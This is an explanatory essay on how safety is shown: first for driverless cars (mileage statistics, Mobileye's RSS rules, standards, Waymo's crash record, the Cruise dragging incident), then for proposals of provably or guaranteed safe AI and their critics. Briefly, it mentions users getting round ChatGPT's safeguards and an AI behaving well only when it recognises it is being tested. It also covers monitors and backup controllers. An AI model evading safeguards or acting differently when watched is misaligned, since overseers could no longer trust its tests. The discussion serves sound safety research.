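If a driverless car is 20 percent safer than human drivers, showing that it is safer takes a test of about 5 billion miles. A test of that length succeeds only about half the time, because the number of deaths is about as likely to be above its expected value as below it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80 percent chance of success takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a fleet of a hundred cars.

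They repeated the calculation for injuries and for crashes of all kinds, which are much more common than deaths.

| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than people, if the car is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the second row are so large because they assume a small improvement. For a car that is 80 percent safer, the approximation is unreliable because too few deaths are expected, but an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. Human drivers would cause about six deaths over that distance, and the car would pass if it caused two or fewer.

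Some safety engineers thought developers should count crashes rather than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, pointed out that seat belts and airbags already keep most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will have them too. On that view, a developer can measure the crash rate in about a million miles and infer the death rate from it. This inference is reasonable if crashes in driverless cars are about as survivable as those in human-driven cars, but it fails for a car that has few minor crashes and occasionally drives into something at full speed.

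Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". They recommended simulation, tests of chosen scenarios, and pilot schemes, with regulations designed to adapt to new evidence. They accepted that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

### Mobileye's formal rules

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance cameras, argued that society would accept driverless cars only if they were a thousand times safer than human drivers. It set a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to test. Changing even one line of the planning software would mean starting the test again. The paper's figure for human drivers, 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, is about three times what RAND's figure implies at 30 miles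 an hour, but the argument still holds with the lower figure.

They did not think simulation would help much, because checking the simulator would be as hard as checking the car. Even if a simulator predicted one car's crash rate perfectly, a new version of the software might have an odd habit that confused other drivers once in a hundred million hours, and nobody would have programmed the simulated drivers to be confused by it.

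Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed instead to prove that the car follows certain rules, which they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to guarantee only that the car never causes a crash, because no rules can keep it out of every crash. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. The rules are mathematical versions of five pieces of ordinary driving advice: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

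The rule for following another car is the simplest. In the worst case the car in front, travelling at speed w, brakes as hard as the rule allows for, at a rate B. It stops after w²/(2B) metres. The car behind, travelling at v, takes a response time r to react, and until then it might even be accelerating at a rate a. In that time it covers vr + ar²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + ar. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and needs up to (v + ar)²/(2b) metres to stop. The gap has to make up the difference:

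d = vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

Take two cars at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 and maximum braking of 8. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres,

which is the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach. Most of it is there because the rule assumes that the car in front has much better brakes. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², 13 metres is enough.

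The proof that this works goes step by step through time. While the gap is larger than d, the cars cannot be touching. When it shrinks to d, the car behind must respond as the rule requires, and the formula guarantees that it can stop in time. The rule covers one pair of cars at a time, so the software can calculate a limit for each neighbour and obey the strictest. Like the safety filters of control theory, the rule can work on top of any driving software, including a neural network.

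Formal methods researchers liked the idea but wanted it stated more formally. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had written equations of motion without putting the rules themselves into a logic, so nobody could derive their consequences mechanically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supplied part of what was missing with a proof of the rule for following another car, done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It also describes monitors, derived from the model used in the proof, that measure whether simulated traffic behaves as the proof assumes.

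### Ice, better brakes and blind sensors

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, checked the car-following rule in a project funded by Intel, which then owned Mobileye. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it can miss a collision because it compares only the two cars' final positions, not their positions along the way.

Suppose the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² and the car in front at only 4, with the other numbers unchanged. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car behind stops well before the point where the car in front stops. But the car behind is still speeding up for the first half second while the car in front slows down, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid a collision. Mobileye's proof had assumed that the car in front brakes harder. This assumption appears in the middle of the proof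 and not in the statement of the result, where an engineer would look for it. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for this case.

The formula's inputs are a much bigger difficulty. For two cars at 25 metres a second, Koopman and colleagues calculated a safe gap of about 41 metres on a good road. If the car behind is on ice and the one in front is on dry tarmac, the safe gap is 727 metres. No one would buy a car that always stayed 727 metres back, but a 41-metre gap is dangerous in winter. Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "near freezing, bridge ahead", and proving a safe distance for each. Each proof is then sound within its region, and the remaining uncertainty is about which region the car is in.

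The RSS proof also assumes that the positions and speeds of everything nearby are known, so it doesn't cover cases where the car misperceives the road. Misperception was the problem in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone.

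Mobileye planned to handle perception errors with three separate sensing systems that would vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system errs less than once in 100,000 hours, and they err independently, any given pair will miss the same danger about once in 10 billion hours. The total for all three pairs, including false alarms as well as misses, is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors an hour, which is within the target. Each system then needs only around 100,000 hours of test data.

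But this depends almost entirely on the systems failing independently. If heavy rain makes two of them miss the same car once in a million hours, the error rate is a thousand times the target, even though each system still passes its own test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors tend to fail differently. In fog, a camera may miss a car while a lidar detects one that isn't there. That's plausible, but Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence applies here too.

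The most lasting part of RSS has been its insistence that assumptions be written down. Every driver assumes that a parked car will probably not pull out and that the car ahead cannot stop dead. Mobileye wanted regulators to set numbers for such assumptions, because the numbers determine both how safe the car is and how cautiously it drives. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which covers such assumptions but does not set the numbers. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which any developer's safety model should consider.

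The standard does not favour Mobileye's formulas over anyone else's. Jack Weast of Intel, one of Koopman's co-authors, chaired the group that wrote it, and IEEE reported that Francesca Favaro of Waymo then took over as acting chair. The standard also doesn't set the numbers, so two companies can both follow it and leave different gaps between vehicles. IEEE (2024) added guidance on how to choose the numbers.

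### Three standards and a safety case

Carmakers already had a safety standard, ISO 26262, which dates from 2011. It deals with malfunctions, such as a steering computer that crashes or a sensor wire that breaks. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. The most serious hazards get the strictest requirements, which include a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures an hour. The standard also prescribes a development process for software, as aviation regulators do.

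ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions, and it would not have saved Elaine Herzberg because nothing in the Uber car that hit her broke. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough. It sorts driving situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers are supposed to fix the dangerous situations they know about and look for the ones they don't. Nobody can count the unknown ones, so deciding when to stop looking is a matter of judgment.

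UL 4600, published in 2020, requires developers to write that judgment down. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, led the drafting. Developers must make a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance, its remote staff and what it does after a crash, and an independent assessor has to check it. The standard includes long lists of prompts about particular hazards for developers to consider. Developers also have to monitor whether their claims remain true on the road. For example, if the safety case relies on the car almost never missing a red light, somebody has to keep counting missed lights. UL 4600 does not set a pass mark or require any particular test.

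Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, published its approach to safety cases in 2023. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", and arguments about the vehicle's hardware, driving and day-to-day operation support it. One of the tests compares the car in simulated near-crashes with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard, a much better driver than the average person. Waymo states that it uses this process to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release, and uses crash statistics to check the process afterwards. Outsiders can read about the methods but cannot inspect most of the evidence.

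### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's public crash statistics are very good. In 2024 Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, a Waymo team, compared the company's first 7.14 million driverless miles with local drivers' record. Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. The team's next peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and separated the crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its main results as 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians.

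By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes on ordinary streets with the number local drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals from those counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Worst outcome of the crash | People (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
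|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The improvement is greatest at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes and Waymo had 15. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, and human drivers would have had 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its figures do not show how often its car was the one hit from behind.

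Such a comparison depends on the human baseline, and Waymo's is fairly careful. It uses police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It counts each vehicle in a crash separately, because a crash between two human drivers is a crash for both of them. Because people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, which critics sometimes question, the reduction would still be 74 percent. The baseline for serious injuries has no such adjustment.

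The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study in July 2026. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The rates include every crash serious enough for a police report, even minor ones, so a smaller improvement than in Waymo's own table is unsurprising.

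Austin was the exception, where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's figures to June 2026 show 90 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in Austin. The two results probably don't conflict. The institute's data cover few miles in Austin because they stop before Waymo opened its service there to the public in 2025. They also include much milder crashes.

City figures that favour Waymo also need careful reading. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, meaning it had none. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same miles in Los Angeles, so Waymo's record there is strong evidence of safer driving. The Atlanta record is weaker evidence, because average human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same miles, with a 15 percent chance of having none.

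### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock asked for 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo and died after being struck by another vehicle. Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes that involved drivers who were not at fault.

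Even if these were the only two, the upper limit on Waymo's rate would be about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the national rate for human drivers. Waymo's cars have therefore not driven enough miles to show whether they are involved in fewer deaths. Waymo agrees, and does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. If its cars were 80 percent safer than human drivers, there would be a good chance of showing it after 580 million miles. Waymo would pass that total around the end of 2027 at the pace of 4 million miles a week quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). However, the national rate is only a rough standard for city streets because it includes motorways and country roads.

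The indirect evidence is better. Waymo had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is hard to reconcile with a high death rate unless its crashes are far more lethal than theirs. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they leave out crashes that only a robotaxi would cause. Bishop's advice to count crashes has worked well so far, and the main thing left to check is his assumption that driverless cars' crashes are about as survivable as human drivers' crashes.

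### The critics and the replies

Koopman, the most persistent critic, has long objected to claims that robotaxis are already saving lives, for the statistical reason above. He and William Widen, a law professor, also argued in 2024 that a good average safety record is not enough. A driverless car could reduce total injuries and still harm more pedestrians, or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person. Courts don't accept ten years of excellent driving as an excuse for running a red light.

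Waymo has a good answer to questions about pedestrians, since injuries to them fell by more than injuries overall. Its published figures leave out fault, so its answer to questions about negligence is weaker.

Other objections concern the human baseline, which includes drunk drivers and old cars. A driverless car could beat it without being safer than a careful person in a new car. Swiss Re, an insurer, worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injuries. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk driving, and nobody has good data on how many miles sober people drive.

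Robotaxis are also sometimes empty, which probably lowers their injury figures a little. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they opened fell by just as much.

Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped. This limits where the results apply more than it undermines them. For instance, they provide little evidence about driving in snow, because none of the five cities gets much.

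The strongest objection is one Mobileye made in 2017. Waymo changes its software constantly, so its 271 million miles combine many versions, and a worse new version would take a long time to show up in the total. Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine different makers' versions of automatic braking, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. Both points are true, but they only show that Waymo cannot use the crash record to approve its next version, and it relies on its safety case for that.

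### A robotaxi that pulled over

In the summer of 2023 Cruise, a General Motors company, claimed that its robotaxis averaged 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers.

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over to clear the lane, as designed for that situation, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

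Cruise's staff knew by the next morning that the robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, but they did not make this clear to all the officials they briefed. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. The company admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of that year.

This appears in the statistics as a single injury crash, which another driver started. Under RSS, the robotaxi would probably not have been responsible for the first impact either. The worst part happened because the car made a manoeuvre meant to improve safety and could not detect the person underneath it. Few human drivers would have moved the car. A hazard analysis can find this kind of problem with little effort if somebody thinks to ask what happens when the car pulls over with a person under it, but no realistic amount of driving would have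 revealed it in advance.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, though no one was injured. American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving round a stopped school bus, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation the following month. Austin's school district then reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

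Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year according to the officials who run American school transport. But most drivers ticketed for it are not ticketed again, whereas every Waymo running the same software is likely to make the same mistake. Crash rates would show the problem only after a car had hit a child. "Stop for a school bus with flashing red lights" is also one of the few rules of the road that an engineer can write down almost exactly, so it is a good candidate for the kind of requirement formal methods researchers want. Detecting the lights and the stop sign correctly is still harder than writing the rule.

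### What regulators ask for

The first UN regulation on automated driving, number 157, came into force in 2021 for cars that drive themselves in motorway traffic. It contains a formula very much in the spirit of RSS. If another car cuts in, and the robot car is closing on it at a speed v, the robot car has to avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

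At a closing speed of 12 metres a second, the car must avoid hitting anything that leaves it more than 1.35 seconds before impact. That limit is the one second of warning the car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds for its reaction. A tester can check this requirement on a track, but it covers only one manoeuvre on one kind of road.

Regulators no longer try to write a formula that covers all driving. In January 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation for all kinds of automated driving systems and sent it to its parent body for a vote that June. Under the draft, the manufacturer must provide a safety case and have a safety management system that the authorities can audit. Officials also run their own tests on tracks and public roads. After a system is approved, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars and report what goes wrong.

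The European Union has had rules for fully driverless vehicles since 2022. They suggest an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, about a third of the rate for American drivers at 30 miles an hour. Confirming this by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a failure, so in practice a manufacturer has to use other evidence to argue that its vehicles meet the target. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a qualitative standard of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The government has planned to implement the whole scheme in 2027.

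The United States relies much more on checks after release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve the driving software before it goes on the road. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes, and it can investigate and press for recalls, as it did over the school buses. States decide who may carry passengers. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

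### How far the answers have merged

Safety cases now organize the other two kinds of evidence, formal rules and road mileage, at least in the UN draft and at Waymo. A formal rule, such as one for following distance, can support one claim in a safety case, and IEEE 2846 helps engineers state what that claim assumes. Road mileage then tests whether the whole argument is sound.

The statistics also work better when a car's mileage is combined with other evidence of its safety. A message on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes this point in reply to Kalra and Paddock. Developers always have some evidence besides mileage, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they could justify beforehand.

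Suppose a new car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, the evidence favours the safer possibility by about eight to one. Engineers whose safety case had justified 90 percent confidence that the car was safer can now be about 99 percent sure. Someone who started at 10 percent should still think the car is slightly more likely to be dangerous than safe. But this initial confidence needs its own justification, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993.

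Outsiders mostly cannot check that justification. The company that writes the full safety case decides how much risk is unreasonable, and the people who see the evidence are its own staff, the assessors it hires and sometimes a regulator. By contrast, anyone can download Waymo's crash data and repeat the calculations, or check Mobileye's proof, as Koopman and colleagues did when they found the missing case. Until Waymo publishes more of its safety case, the public evidence that its cars are safe will consist mainly of miles they have already driven.

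## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI and their critics since 2016

Mobileye wanted to prove that its cars obey five driving rules, whatever software chooses the route. Some researchers want similar but much broader proofs for advanced AI. Developers would describe the world a system acts in, specify what it must not cause there, and prove that it will not. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough for such a proof to be strong evidence of safety.

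### From verified AI to provably safe AGI

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was an early call to verify the designs of AI systems. It suggested building them from components whose individual guarantees combine to guarantee the whole system. Its encouraging examples were seL4, a verified operating system kernel, and HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA to build software that attackers cannot break into.

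A few months later, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explained in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* why this would be hard. Verification requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. Engineers can supply all three for a computer chip, but for a car in rush-hour traffic they may be unable even to list the features of the environment that matter.

Engineers usually deal with an unknown environment by modeling it as able to do anything within broad limits. Seshia and colleagues warned that in traffic this would produce too many false alarms to be useful. For example, if any pedestrian in the model can jump into the road at any moment, no moving car can be verified as safe.

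They recommended writing a specification for the whole system and not for its learned component, since a rule such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down. They also wanted the car to check while driving that the assumptions behind its proof still held.

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, was also divided at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley mostly studied mathematical models of ideal reasoners, while teams at OpenAI and DeepMind ran experiments on training systems from human feedback. Neither group focused mainly on verifying particular machines.

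Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest proposal for guaranteed safe AI in *Provably safe systems*. They considered fine-tuning neural networks to match human preferences valuable but inadequate, and thought proof was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, and that a simple program can check any proof with little computation.

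Tegmark and Omohundro started from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets some requirement, and the computer checks the proof before running the program, so nobody has to trust the program's author. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend this to hardware. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety.

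They expected that the finished systems would mostly not be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs attached. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro compared this with drug regulation, where a company must prove that a drug is safe before selling it. Drug companies do so through clinical trials, which test a sample of people. The comparison is therefore a good argument for demanding evidence before release, but it does not show that the evidence must be a theorem.

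### World model, specification and verifier

In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) combined several such plans into one framework. Its 17 authors included Seshia, Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to have warned of catastrophe. Christian Szegedy, who had helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who had helped build Reluplex, were also co-authors.

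Proponents of guaranteed safe AI cite ChatGPT as a reason not to rely on tests. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The proponents also argue that an AI system might recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. Tests could not rule this out, because their results apply to use only if the system meets similar inputs there.

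A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or each action it proposes, against the specification within the world model. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks its proposals one at a time.

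The world model has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. It can give probabilities for events such as the roll of a die. The probabilities of a stranger's next move may be unknown, so the model lists everything the stranger might do and the verifier has to check every case. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all effects relevant to the specification and to err on the side of including too much.

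They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. "Keep the risk of a blackout below one in a million" qualifies, because a system that has achieved this need not reduce the risk further. "Make people as happy as possible" has no point at which it is fully satisfied, and a powerful system might pursue it in ways nobody wanted. Ideally, the public would help decide what risk is acceptable.

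Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options by how much safety each would give if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
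| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against scientists' models | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Random variations on test templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures |
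| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated search that also looks inside the system |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what is still uncovered |
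| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 10 would have satisfied the critics of 1979, but they consider level 9 enough for formal proofs because people can read the proof checker, which may need only a few hundred lines of code, instead of the proof.

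A high level in one column does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof based on a level 1 world model guarantees only what would happen in a simulator that nobody understands.

### An example from the power grid

The framework's eight worked examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Balancing a power grid shows more clearly than either of these how the framework's parts fit together, because engineers already have good equations for it.

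Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, automatic equipment disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid. Suppose an AI system decides, for each half-hour, which power stations will run and how much battery power to keep in reserve.

The world model says how fast the frequency f falls when supply is short by L gigawatts:

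df/dt = −50L/(2E).

Here E is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in gigajoules. Wind and solar farms add little to E because they connect to the grid through electronics. The model allows any single power station to fail at any moment, which removes up to 1.5 gigawatts, and allows the demand forecast to be wrong by up to 0.3 gigawatts, so L can be as high as 1.8 gigawatts. The frequency may start anywhere above 49.8 hertz, and the batteries make up the whole shortfall after T seconds.

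The specification requires the frequency to stay above 49.2 hertz. The verifier works out the lowest frequency the model allows, which is

49.8 − 25LT/E.

The verifier can check each plan without examining how the AI produced it. The AI's first plan has E = 100 and T = 1. The lowest frequency is 49.8 − 0.45 = 49.35 hertz, and the verifier approves the plan. A cheaper plan uses more wind power, which lowers E to 60. The frequency could then fall to 49.05 hertz, and the verifier rejects the plan. If the AI adds faster batteries, with T = 0.7, the lowest frequency is about 49.28 hertz and the plan passes.

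Real events can still violate the assumptions. In August 2019 lightning struck a British power line. An offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators then disconnected at almost the same time. The grid lost about 1.9 gigawatts, while its operator had about 1 gigawatt in reserve for the largest single loss. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and about 1.1 million customers lost power. Some trains also shut down automatically and needed a technician to restart them, which no model of the grid's frequency would have predicted.

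A verifier that assumed only one failure at a time would have approved that day's plan. Stating the assumption would not have helped much, because Britain's published grid rules already included it. Regulators had accepted it because covering rarer combinations of failures costs more.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the guarantee account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most e in each period, a plan proved safe for n periods is safe with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. For a year of half-hour periods (n = 17,520), the guaranteed probability is 17 percent if e is one in 10,000 and 98 percent if e is one in a million.

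But somebody has to justify the one-in-a-million figure. By the formula for failure-free testing, showing it from experience alone would take 3 million half-hours, or about 171 years, without a surprise. Old records and knowledge of physics can provide some of the confidence, but testing has the same limits for the world model as it had for the flight computer.

For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two do not match. Operators cannot simply switch off a power grid's controller, so the AI would have to keep the grid in a state from which the backup could recover.

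### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Doubts about provable safety are older than the framework. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that physicists might revise the theories a proof relied on, and that any AGI simple enough to prove things about would need an infeasible amount of computing.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues on more practical grounds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, the verifier would need detailed data on the initial state of everything relevant. Dickson uses NASA's Perseverance lander to show how little a real proof covers. Its software was guaranteed to run as designed, but nobody had proved that the lander would land safely on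 Mars or that a transistor would not fail on the way.

Omohundro replied that general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics do give physicists complete laws for everyday phenomena. He may well be right, but this does not answer Dickson, because nobody can calculate from those laws how a human body will respond to a new drug, so researchers measure it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

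Omohundro's other, much better reply is that engineers don't have to verify whatever system they find, because they can design systems to be verifiable, just as bridge engineers choose shapes whose strength they can calculate. This works for chips, locks and power grids, but not for the human immune system or the world economy, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

Nora Ammann, another of the 17, answered the point about initial conditions in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a sound model can be vague. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that needs only that bound will hold. Similarly, the verifier in the grid example needs to know only that the frequency starts above 49.8, not its exact value.

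The more possibilities a model allows, however, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve, a problem Seshia and colleagues described in 2016. Mobileye's rule for following distance has this problem once it allows for ice. Each application needs its own check of whether a sound model can also be precise enough to use.

Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and this was good enough to beat most people. The robot is good evidence that a simplified model can produce skilled behaviour, but a safety guarantee would also need a limit on the model's error, which Ammann acknowledges nobody had proved.

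Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI system can be dangerous by reliably carrying out complicated plans, it must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong.

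These disagreements are about facts, and the answers will probably differ between fields. For example, a few measured quantities describe a power grid's frequency quite well, but nobody knows which quantities would be enough to describe "does not harm people".

### DNA, decimal places and cost

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on random inputs and has about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he likes formal verification but thinks some papers claim far too much for it.

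Hatfield-Dodds mainly criticised the idea that a DNA synthesiser should require proof that its products are safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of human DNA and RNA does, and a proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond current methods. He said this amounted to asking for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is convincing as a criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario. The later framework includes a more modest proposal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Engineers could specify that today, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no knowledge of biology. But the proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Another of the framework's examples is much more ambitious, because it requires a limit on the risk that a given sequence has harmful uses. Hatfield-Dodds's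 objection applies fully to that example.

He also argued that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verifiers can handle, and that a proof which treats rounded numbers as exact is irrelevant to the real model. The first point is clearly right, since the networks used in the verification competition are much smaller. The second is too strong, because rounding rarely changes an answer unless someone deliberately causes it to. Neither point applies to a system like the grid planner, whose verifier checks plans rather than weights.

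Hatfield-Dodds also objected to that version, arguing that a world model only moves the problem, because developers must then convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, especially for a regulator who wants to challenge them. But a written list of threats does this too, and takes far less work. The formal model is worth the extra work where the danger comes from combinations of events that nobody would think to list, and where the equations are good enough to reveal them.

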